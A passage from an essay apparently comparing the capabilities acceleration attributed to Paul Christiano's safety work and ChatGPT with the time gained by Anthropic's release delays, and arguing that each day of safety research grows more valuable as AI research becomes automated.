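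By this measure, the few days of acceleration that Christiano estimated for his own work are about as large as the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. The one to four weeks he estimated for ChatGPT are comparable to the effect of the 14-day wait. These comparisons are rough, because he was guessing about progress years earlier and the AI Futures Project was modelling a period of rapid automation. Still, anyone who thinks Anthropic's delay is worthwhile for the time it gains can't dismiss an acceleration of a few days as trivial.

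Each day available for safety research may also become more valuable as AI progress accelerates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's worry that automation will rapidly increase the quantity and quality of AI research labour. In his September statement, Christiano wrote that the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer. At that speed, a single day would bring more than two weeks of progress at the earlier average rate. A safety result that saved capabilities researchers three days in 2020 left safety researchers three fewer days with models like GPT-3, whereas the same saving during such an acceleration would leave them three fewer days with the most dangerous models they had ever studied.
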